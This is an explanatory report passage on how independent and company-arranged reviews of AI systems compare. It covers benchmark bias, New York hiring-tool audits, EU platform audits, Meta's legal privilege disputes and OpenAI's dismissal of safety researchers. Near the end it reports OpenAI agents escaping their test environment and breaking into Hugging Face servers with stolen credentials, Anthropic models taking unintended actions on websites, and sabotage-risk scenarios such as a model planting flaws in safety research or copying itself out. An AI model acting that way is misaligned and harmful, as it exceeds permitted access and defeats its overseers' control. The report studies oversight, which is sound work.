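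*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested whether developers cherry-pick the benchmarks they publicise by comparing models' estimated abilities on those benchmarks with their abilities on others. Models did slightly better on the publicised ones, by 0.12 units on the study's scale, but the difference was not much larger than random groupings of the benchmarks would produce. This is some evidence against widespread cherry-picking, but it does not rule out smaller effects, or inflated scores on publicised and unpublicised benchmarks alike.

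The direction of a gap between two scores is sometimes evidence against bias. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on how to train an open model, lists conflicting scores for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on a test of long conversations. NVIDIA reported 58.29, while the leaderboard run by the benchmark's owner listed 45.34. NVIDIA published its figure as a comparison for its own model, so bias toward that model would have lowered OpenAI's score.

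A lower score is sometimes better for the developer. On a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon, a low score is reassuring, and a developer could get one by giving the model few attempts and no tools. Researchers looking for bias therefore need to know which result would have suited the developer on each test. A simple average of developers' scores minus outsiders' would mix tests where a high score suits the developer with tests where a low score does.

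Developers and outsiders can get different results even with the same questions and settings, because they have different access to the model. A developer can test a model before release, switch off its safety filters and examine its internal workings. Most outsiders have to use the public product. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 African evaluation projects and found none that documented access to the unreleased versions or internal workings of proprietary models. The projects' results came too late to influence the decision to release a model.

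Outsiders may also depend on the developer for that limited access. Uhura, a benchmark for African languages, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic using free credits from OpenAI. Adan and colleagues do not show that the credits affected the results, but they cite an argument that researchers who rely on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them future access. If that is right, an outsider without an audit contract can still have a reason to be lenient.

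Outsiders could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. In the mathematics example, the outsider could rerun the test with the developer's prompt, code tool and four attempts. A score near 87.5 would show that the settings explained the gap, and the two sides could then debate which settings suit the requirement. If the score stayed well below that, the outsider could next test the same version of the model with the same access as the developer. Only a gap that remained after both steps would point to an error or to misreporting. Few outsiders can attempt this now because they don't know the developer's settings.

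### What only the developer knows

On some topics, outsiders have nothing to retest. Only the developer can say with authority where its training data came from, how many people labelled the data and what those people earned. That is probably why Reuel and colleagues found no outside evaluations of labour. Outsiders can estimate a model's energy use from its hardware and running time, but the resulting emissions depend on where the data centre gets its electricity. One interviewee complained that some computing providers won't even give the data centre's postcode.

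Developers sometimes publish fairness results and environmental figures long after releasing a model. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after the model came out. Environmental figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large appeared between six months and a year and a half after release. By then, many customers had already chosen a model.

Replacing the developer with an independent reviewer would help with these topics only if the reviewer could demand the records. Reuel and colleagues recommend that governments require developers to disclose such information. But a published figure for moderators' pay would still come from the developer, and someone would need to see the payroll to check it.

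## Audits required by law and what regulators found

Governments can order a company to hire an auditor and publish the findings. New York City does this for hiring tools under Local Law 144, and the European Union does it for the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act. Under both laws, the company picks and pays its auditor, so these are second-party reviews under the strict definition. A public body enforces each law and may reach a different conclusion about the same company.

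### What a New York hiring audit measures

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for race and sex bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool.

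The auditor's main job is to calculate impact ratios. An impact ratio is the rate at which the tool selects members of one group, divided by the highest rate for any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

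Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, not even the 0.8 of the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5, comply fully with the law and keep using the tool, though it could still be sued under another law. Early news coverage gave a different impression. Gerchick and colleagues quote one outlet as reporting that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist".

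An impact ratio can also make a tool look fairer than it is, even if the auditor calculates it correctly. One reason is pooling. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's own example of the calculation seems to merge data from different jobs and even different employers. With invented numbers, the effect could look like this:

| | Men who advance | Women who advance | Lower impact ratio |
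|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Job B | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both jobs together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

The tool treats women badly in one job and men badly in the other, but the pooled figure shows perfect equality.

Using the median can cause a similar problem. Suppose a tool scores 200 applicants, and 55 of the 100 men and 45 of the 100 women score above the median. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the audits for relying on measures that do not match how employers use the tools.

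Many applicants also don't state their race or sex. If 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, the ratio is 0.84. But if another 40 people left the question blank and 10 of them advance, the true ratio would be 0.74 if all 40 were women and 0.98 if all were men. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data of this kind, they found that tools' ratios could often fall below 0.8.

### Who may carry out the audit

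The city's rules exclude auditors who have been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool, who are employed by the employer or the vendor during the audit, or who have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. Being paid for the audit does not disqualify an auditor, and the same auditor can do the audit every year. An auditor who meets these rules may therefore still depend on the client for future work, as the plants' auditors in Gujarat did.

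*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules largely let the auditor, or some future standards body, decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024) draws on interviews with more than a dozen auditors and other experts. The institute, a British research organisation, and Data & Society, an American non-profit, conducted the interviews together. The interviewees' firms sold four services: preparing a company for its audit, auditing it, advising it on fixing any problems, and certifying that somebody else had audited it properly.

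They disagreed about whether one firm should sell several of these services to the same client. Some of those who prepared companies refused to audit anyone, because they thought an auditor should never give advice. Others saw no conflict. Two said that wider consulting paid better than audits, the situation that worried the SEC about accounting firms. But one auditor argued that working closely with clients had improved their data and made the audit better. Bond ratings may involve the same trade-off between knowledge and leniency.

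Some employers reportedly assigned the audit to another of their own departments because they considered it independent of the department using the tool. That would be a first-party review, which is hard to reconcile with the rule against auditors who work for the employer.

The interviewees complained most about getting data. The law puts duties on employers, but the vendor usually holds the records and may refuse to share them. One auditor said it would be very easy to pick rows of a client's data that gave excellent results, although the auditor's own firm would not do so. Another described a client that had no record of applicants' gender and assumed that half were men and half women. An impact ratio calculated from such a guess cannot measure bias, even if the auditor is independent.

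### Employers decide whether the law applies

Local Law 144 covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. A tool meets this test under the city's rules if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in another way.

Suppose two employers use the same tool. The first weights the tool's score at 40 per cent and two other criteria at 30 per cent each, so it needs an audit. The second weights the score at 30 per cent, an interview at 40 per cent and references at 30 per cent, so it doesn't need one. An applicant can't see these weights, and the law provides no formal way to challenge the employer's own decision that it is exempt.

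The wording was disputed while the city was drafting its rules. Hiring platforms and vendors commented that the law was too broad, and one platform proposed letting internal teams do the audits. Civil-society groups wanted the city to drop the words "substantially assist", which they expected employers to use to avoid the law, but the words stayed in. Audit firms supported a requirement for independent auditors, a role they would fill themselves. One of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees blamed a "quite heavy lobby" by large employment companies for narrowing the law. Companies can thus affect the outcome of a review by influencing the standard before they hire an auditor.

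### How few audits employers posted

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt to measure how many employers complied. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, looking for audit reports and for notices telling applicants about an automated tool. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer.

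| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Wright and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as mass disobedience. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have hidden the report on a page the students missed. Some employers may also send the notice only to applicants, and the students did not apply. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that complied but not the ones that broke the law.

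When the researchers emailed employers to check their results, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One firm said it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to retailers or warehouses.

A longer search by Gerchick, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and her colleagues took hundreds of hours and had found only 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by November 2024. About 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had posted one. The city keeps no public collection of the reports, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which makes it hard to see whether a tool has improved.

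### The results that employers did publish

The audits in Wright and colleagues' sample contained 386 impact ratios, and only 9 were below 0.8. But some of the auditors whom the Ada Lovelace Institute and Data & Society interviewed said that in their experience many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covers and then declined to post the audit.

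Audit firms have a commercial reason to say that hiring tools need checking, so their estimate of how many fail deserves some caution. Their account of unpublished audits is easier to believe because it doesn't make their product look good. It also matches one case that outsiders could check, in which an employer removed its report before the Cornell students began their search. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. The employer may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not answer the researchers' questions.

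Employers have a financial reason not to publish a bad result. A fine at the top rate of $1,500 a day adds up to $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 could serve as evidence in it. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise clients that breaking the posting rule is safer. If so, the published audits would be misleading even if every auditor were honest, because employers would withhold bad results. Oostrom found the same selective publication in drug trials.

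Published reports also have gaps. City rules let auditors leave out any racial group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, since a ratio based on a handful of people means little. Employers used this exemption for 20 per cent of the impact ratios in the Cornell sample, mostly those for Indigenous groups. As a result, the smallest groups get the least protection from the audit.

### Two public bodies and the same 32 companies

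In December 2025, the Office of the New York State Comptroller, which audits public agencies, published its findings on how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. Using lists compiled by Cornell and the ACLU, the city's department had earlier reviewed 32 companies that had posted audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and identified at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

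According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and whether the employer had posted the results properly. One company can have several violations, so 17 potential violations does not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

Employers pay neither body, so dependence on fees cannot explain the gap. Effort and expertise are more likely explanations. The Comptroller found that when the department assessed these companies, it did not use its workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both. In DeAngelo's terms, the department had a low chance of discovering a breach, so its willingness to report one hardly mattered. If all 17 violations were real and included the department's single case, the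 department had discovered about 6 per cent of them.

The two bodies also had different incentives. The Comptroller risked little by raising a false alarm, since its staff only had to call a violation "potential", while the department would have to defend a fine if the employer contested it. The Comptroller was also auditing the department, not the employers, so every violation the department had missed strengthened the case against it. The 17 findings may still be right, but some of the gap may come from the Comptroller's lower threshold for reporting a violation. Measuring how much would require another review of the same 32 companies by someone who did not know either result.

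### What the city's regulator could see

In June 2025, six months before the Comptroller published, the department's commissioner told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The city had given it no new resources to make up for this when the department took on the law. The department had chosen an "education-first approach", explaining the rules to employers and workers, and had not received many complaints.

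The low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying. Hoodline (2026) reports that the department received only two complaints about hiring tools in the period the Comptroller reviewed. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline and found that 75 per cent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

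Rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them, let alone that the employer gave the score enough weight for the law to apply. This probably explains the lack of complaints better than lost calls do. Even if three-quarters of real complaints also went astray, the two that arrived would suggest only about eight attempts in two years, in a city with millions of workers. A regulator that waits for complaints will find few of the faults that applicants can't detect.

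Sources disagree about whether the department could investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to do so or to demand records. Timko and Schmidt, summarising the Comptroller, say that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely used it. Both may be partly right, because officials can read posted audits and follow up leads from other agencies without the power to demand an employer's records. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells hiring-tool audits and benefits from the expectation of tougher enforcement. Most of their account agrees with that of DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers.

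Local Law 144 also limited the department's authority. The department could check whether an employer had posted an audit, but it could not act on a bad ratio. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can act on discrimination, but it rarely saw the kind of figures that the city's audits contain because, as Wright and colleagues note, it would normally have to pursue a complaint to obtain them.

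An independent regulator is not necessarily the strictest reviewer. The city's department took no money from employers and had no contract to lose, yet it found fewer problems than the Comptroller did. The students and campaigners who had supplied its list of companies had also led people to suspect more problems than it found. An official with no special training, no extra staff and only two complaints may clear a company because nothing has prompted a closer look.

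### The city's reply and what has changed

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to clarify how people can complain, train its staff, track each complaint, consult the technology office and check whether employers renew their audits every year. It also agreed to interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

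The department declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. These refusals weaken its main argument, because a regulator that finds little evidence of a problem has not shown that the problem is small if it turned down work that might have produced such evidence. Still, the department may have had better uses for its staff, since it also enforces laws on unpaid wages, sick leave and consumer fraud, where the victims are easier to identify.

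The department has changed a good deal since then. Samuel Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became its commissioner around the start of 2026. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026) lists a proposed budget of about $78.5 million for the coming financial year, with 409 staff in post and authority to employ 561, the most the department has ever had. The city plans to add 181 positions by the 2029 financial year.

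WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November warning to clients, predicts more aggressive enforcement and lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing city laws.

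It is less clear whether this extends to Local Law 144. Levine's testimony in May listed cases against delivery apps, fast-food franchises, a car dealer and several employment agencies, but none under the hiring-tool law. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. Hoodline reports that a bill introduced in May would create an office to take online complaints about AI and recommend enforcement. The office could make complaining easier, but applicants would still have to find out that a tool had scored them.

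If the department now goes back to the 32 companies with more staff and its own workbook, a sharp rise in violations found would suggest that its funding and priorities had been holding it back. The other conditions would be unchanged, since employers would still choose and pay their auditors and the law's wording would be the same.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms in the EU

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services create, explain their advertising, let users challenge decisions to remove posts, and give researchers access to public data, among other duties. Under Article 37, each of these companies must pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year.

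Unlike an auditor in New York, a platform's auditor must reach a verdict, which can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the verdict is not "positive", the auditor must recommend improvements, and the company has a month to adopt a report explaining what it will do or why it disagrees. The company must also publish the audit, although it can remove confidential information.

The Act's independence clause is stricter than New York's in some respects. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. The fee cannot depend on the result. But the platform still chooses the auditor, and the same firm can do the audit for ten years in a row, whereas even the old rules in Gujarat allowed only three. The clause restricts the auditor's consulting income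 but does little to reduce its interest in being hired for the next year's audit.

A reviewer paid by the company under review may still criticize it. The Ada Lovelace Institute mentions a civil-rights audit that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, commissioned before the Act existed. The audit found failures on matters including voter suppression and hate speech. A company may want a paid reviewer to criticize it when the public already suspects a problem, because a clean report would not be convincing.

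The European Commission enforces the Act against the largest platforms and can reach its own conclusions about whether a platform met duties that an auditor has already examined. In December 2025 it fined X after finding that the site's blue "verified" ticks misled users, that its public record of advertisements was inadequate, and that it had obstructed researchers' access to public data. On the same day it accepted binding commitments from TikTok to improve its record of advertisements. Two months earlier it had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get public data, and that Meta's systems for reporting illegal content and appealing against moderation decisions were inadequate.

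Some of these outcomes are a stronger check on the auditors than others. The decision on X is a final finding, though a court can overturn it. A preliminary finding is closer to a formal accusation, which the company can still answer. Commitments end a case without a ruling on whether the company broke the law, so the TikTok decision cannot show whether an auditor was right about the advertising record.

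A fair comparison also has to cover the same article of the Act and the same period. An audit looks at one year, and a company may have changed its system before or after the months the Commission examined. Auditors test controls and samples against criteria they partly choose themselves, because many of the Act's duties are vague, such as "appropriate" accuracy. The Commission decides what the law means, and it can demand internal documents, inspect premises and question staff. If an auditor approves a design the Commission later condemns, the auditor may have been lenient, had less evidence, or read an unclear article in a way that was reasonable at the time.

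If a paid auditor gave a negative opinion on a duty and the Commission later found that the platform had breached it, their agreement would be good evidence that the fee did not decide the verdict. The lack of a Commission challenge to a positive opinion is much weaker evidence, for the same reason as in New York. The Commission opens a limited number of cases and chooses them partly based on complaints, political concern and available staff, so it may never have checked the opinion.

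## Company lawyers and safety staff as reviewers

A company's own lawyers and safety staff have usually reviewed an AI system before an auditor or regulator sees it. They can read internal records, question the engineers and change the product before anyone uses it. In DeAngelo's terms, they have a high chance of discovering a fault. Whether they will report it is less certain, because they answer to managers who want to release the product, and outsiders rarely see their conclusions.

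### Whom in-house counsel serves

In-house counsel are lawyers employed by a company, and their client is the company, not the manager who asks the question or the people who use the product. Companies have an interest in obeying the law, so good counsel will often oppose a plan. In a 2025 order in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc., et al*, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia writes that a lawyer must urge a client to abandon illegal plans. She quotes a remark attributed to the American lawyer Elihu Root, that about half of a decent lawyer's practice is "telling would-be clients that they are damned fools and should stop".

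The company's interest can differ from the public's when the law permits something harmful, is unclear, or carries a small penalty. In New York, for example, a company lawyer could properly advise an employer to keep the weight it gives a hiring tool's score just below the level that triggers the audit requirement. This would be legal and save the employer money, but applicants would lose the audit.

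### Legal privilege and AI assessments

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential exchanges with a lawyer secret, even from a court, if their purpose was legal advice. An engineer who found that a hiring tool disadvantaged women might otherwise not tell the company's lawyers, for fear that the message would come out in a lawsuit. The privilege lets lawyers learn of such problems early and press the company to fix them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, argues in its *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) that clients who are unsure of secrecy will be less candid. It quotes a Supreme Court warning that an uncertain privilege is little better than none.

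The same secrecy lets a company ignore counsel's warning without applicants or regulators finding out. The privilege belongs to the company, not the employee, as Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) explains, so the engineer has no right to waive it.

Privilege does not cover every compliance record, however. In a lawsuit over Meta's alleged use of pirated material, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in 2025 that an employee's log entries were not privileged, even though one of them changed an item's status to "LEGAL_REVIEW". He was carrying out a compliance policy rather than asking for legal advice. The court did treat lawyers' advice in the same log as privileged.

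If a vendor ran a bias assessment through its legal department and an applicant later sued in an American federal court, the different parts would probably fare like this:

| Part of the assessment | Could the applicant obtain it? |
|---|---|
| An engineer's confidential question to counsel about whether the tool is lawful | No |
| Counsel's written answer | No |
| The tool's pass rates for men and women | Usually yes, even if counsel has seen them |
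| A form marked "legal review" that contains no advice | Yes |
| A bias test that counsel asked for | Disputed, and likely to depend on whether its main purpose was legal or business |

The applicant has to sue first, and people seldom sue over a tool they don't know about. Until someone sues, legal privilege matters less than the fact that companies rarely have to publish internal reviews.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

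Leaks occasionally show what internal reviewers approved. Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) revealed a Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It defined which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products.

Meta's rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, according to Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). They also allowed the chatbots to give false medical information and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Salon (2025) quotes an example the rules called acceptable, in which a chatbot tells an eight-year-old that "every inch of you is a masterpiece".

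Horwitz, the Reuters reporter, found in the document that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them that month. The document contained a caveat that its standards did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers.

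Senator Edward Markey wrote to Meta's chief executive about its chatbots in 2023. In a new letter, he complained that Meta had not revised the rules until Reuters made them public, and called this evidence that the company had no regard for child safety. Meta says it made the change slightly earlier, when Reuters asked questions. By either account, Meta corrected the rules because a journalist took an interest, after several departments had approved them.

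This is good evidence that Meta's internal review failed, but it reveals little about why. The lawyers may have considered only whether any law forbade each kind of reply. They may have objected to some passages and been overruled, or approved a long document without studying every example. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that some of what Meta allowed puzzled her. She distinguished between a platform that lets users post troubling material and one that produces it. Reviewers used to writing rules for users' posts might have applied the same permissive standard to chatbots, though there is no direct evidence that Meta's did.

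Review by several departments also adds less protection when their judgments aren't independent. If three departments each had a 50% chance of stopping a bad rule and judged it separately, one bad rule in eight would get through. If two of them deferred to the third, half would. Departments with the same employer and the same launch date are unlikely to be fully independent of one another.

### Meta's lawyers and research on teenagers

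In the chatbot case, lawyers approved a finished document. Another dispute is over whether Meta's lawyers influenced the evidence itself, in research on teenagers' use of social media. Lawyers could give the same advice about a study of a chatbot.

The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023, alleging violations of its consumer protection law. Meta handed over four documents containing messages that its researchers had exchanged between November 2022 and July 2023, when the company already faced related lawsuits. It then demanded them back as privileged. Judge Williams read them privately and described what the researchers said the lawyers had advised:

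- In two documents, the advice was to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them.
- Another described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk in lawsuits.
- The last concerned legal advice on a presentation to executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

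In October 2025 Williams ruled that Meta could not use privilege to withhold the documents. She applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime, a fraud or, in the District, certain other serious misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to "obfuscate its potential liability", but said she was not deciding whether it had.

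Meta called the exchanges routine and appropriate discussions between lawyers and their client, and said that no research findings had been deleted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supported Meta's appeal, argued that lawyers often correct drafts in which an employee presents a guess as the company's conclusion, or someone with no legal training writes "this is negligence". If such advice counted as obfuscation, the Chamber said, almost any advice on reducing legal risk could lose its protection.

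These points are reasonable. A careless sentence in a research report can mislead a jury, and a lawyer who corrects it may make the report more accurate. According to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*, a Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should not publish its user research because an earlier leak had shown that people would misinterpret and misrepresent it. But the advice Williams described went beyond wording, and removing a finding because an investigator could use it does not make the research more accurate.

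### Why judges disagreed about the same documents

Two California courts considered the same four documents in January 2026 and sided with Meta on the crime-fraud exception. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, sets out the federal court's reasoning. For two of the documents, the researchers had discussed changes to a study proposal that they did not make. In all four cases Meta had kept the earlier versions, so nobody had destroyed evidence. The court ordered Meta to hand over those versions, which would let the plaintiffs see what had changed. If Meta failed to do so, the plaintiffs could argue for the exception again.

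The judges applied different standards of proof and considered different evidence. Williams needed only probable cause to apply the exception, whereas federal courts in California must find that it more likely than not applies. A judge who saw a 40 per cent chance of misconduct might therefore rule against Meta in Washington and for it in California. According to the Chamber, the federal court also considered sworn statements from Meta's employees that Williams had declined to consider. None of these judges worked for either side, so loyalty to a client cannot explain their disagreement.

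Meta asked the District's Court of Appeals to intervene, but in July 2026 the court refused because it found no "clear and indisputable error", according to a case summary by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). The judges therefore let the ruling stand without necessarily agreeing with it.

The California approach works well when somebody edits a report, because outsiders can compare the drafts. It helps much less when the research is never done. The Los Angeles court held that privilege covers advice on the direction of a client's future research, provided nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in the litigation. If counsel persuades an AI company not to test whether its chatbot harms teenagers, there will be no earlier draft to hand over, and the company will know of fewer problems to fix.

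A later ruling would expose more of company lawyers' influence on research. In August 2026, four states suing Meta wanted testimony from Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher who said in-house lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, refused to exclude it outright. She considered a lawyer's comments on ongoing research to be business advice, which privilege does not protect. She would decide on each communication separately, and ruled that one document was protected because it consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion. She also doubted that Sattizahn's work was relevant, since he had studied virtual reality. According to the Daily Journal, a Los Angeles judge had restricted his testimony in a similar case under California's own privilege rules.

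Five days after that hearing, state attorneys general announced that Meta would pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The settlement ended the trial before a verdict. Meta agreed to let an independent auditor assess its new safety features for teenagers, including how well they work. The company said the agreement built on its longstanding efforts to support teenagers and parents.

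### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Safety staff test models, investigate incidents and advise on whether a product is ready. They often know more than lawyers about what a system does, but they have less professional protection. A California lawyer can cite the profession's rules of conduct when refusing to help destroy evidence, while a safety researcher has no licensing body or comparable code to cite.

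OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the dismissals became public on 1 October 2026. The background was an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July. A group of OpenAI's AI agents had got out of their test environment and, with stolen login details, broken into servers at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

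OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired breached its trust by violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan (2026) notes in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company gave no more specific reason.

The researchers deny mishandling information. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but got no further details. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' open letter, Balesni was working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI models, and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. They addressed the letter to OpenAI's own safety oversight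 bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers might have broken a rule while acting in good faith, and OpenAI might have enforced it more strictly because the information was about an embarrassing incident. To judge this, an outsider would need to see the policy, the material the researchers shared and how OpenAI had treated employees who made similar mistakes on commercial projects, none of which is public. If OpenAI had dismissed those employees too, its account would be much more credible.

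The dismissals could still affect other reviewers. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they used to. Fired employees are not neutral witnesses to morale, but their account is plausible even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them. Staff who cannot tell which exchange with METR was unacceptable may avoid borderline exchanges, and an outside investigator would then learn less. OpenAI could reduce this caution by explaining the dismissals precisely, though confidentiality or employment law might limit what it can say.

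### When companies report their own failures

AI companies sometimes disclose unwelcome findings from their own reviewers. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident and brought in METR. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites.

These disclosures are weaker evidence of a general habit of candour, because outsiders might have exposed both incidents anyway. Hugging Face could have discovered the break-in and announced it, and website owners might have noticed what Anthropic's models had done. A company that expects exposure has good reason to publish first, so that it can explain the problem in its own words. A company's report of a serious fault that nobody outside could have found, such as a failed safety test on a model it never released, would be more persuasive.

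### The refusals that nobody sees

Leaks, lawsuits and voluntary disclosures are not a representative sample of internal reviews. Reporters look for scandals, and a lawyer who quietly stops a harmful feature gives them nothing to report. Suppose two legal departments each review 100 seriously flawed AI features in a year. One blocks 95 and approves 5, while the other blocks 20 and approves 80. If reporters expose four of the features each approved, the two departments will look equally bad from outside.

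Privilege makes this harder to correct. If a company published its lawyers' refusals as evidence that they were strict, it could lose the right to withhold related advice. Williams held in her order that general public statements about Meta's research had not waived the company's privilege, because they disclosed no specific advice from counsel. By that reasoning, it would probably be safer for a company to publish only the number of features its lawyers had blocked, and not what they wrote. Outsiders would still have to trust the count, and a high number could mean either that the lawyers were strict or that the engineers had proposed many reckless features.

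Experiments could separate lawyers' judgment from the cases they happen to receive. Eigen and Listokin (2012) came close by randomly assigning law students to one side of a mock appeal, and found that the students tended to think their side had the stronger case. But in-house counsel have a reason for caution that the students lacked, since overly optimistic advice can lead the client to lose a lawsuit. Researchers could give the AIReg-Bench excerpts to in-house and government lawyers and ask each for a confidential estimate of the chance of a breach. If the estimates matched, the researchers could then ask what each lawyer would advise, to see whether working for a company or the government affected the advice.

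## Outside reviews that AI developers arrange

Outsiders rarely learn what evidence a company's lawyers and safety staff had when they approved a product. One exception is a series of reviews of Anthropic by METR, the non-profit that OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic reports periodically on the dangers its Claude models pose. Since 2025 it has let METR read unpublished versions of some of these reports and comment on them publicly, so the company and an outsider have judged much the same material.

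METR took no payment for the longest of these reviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which developers measure the use of their models. METR also has its own money. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. But it depends on Anthropic for access, and their agreements give Anthropic some control over what METR publishes. Under the strict definition, this makes METR a second-party reviewer, even though it took no fee.

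### An internal and an external review of the same report

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on "sabotage risk" from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. Sabotage risk is the danger that a model, acting on its own and against its developer's wishes, contributes to a later catastrophe, for example by planting flaws in safety research or copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team reviewed the report, as did METR, an outside organization.

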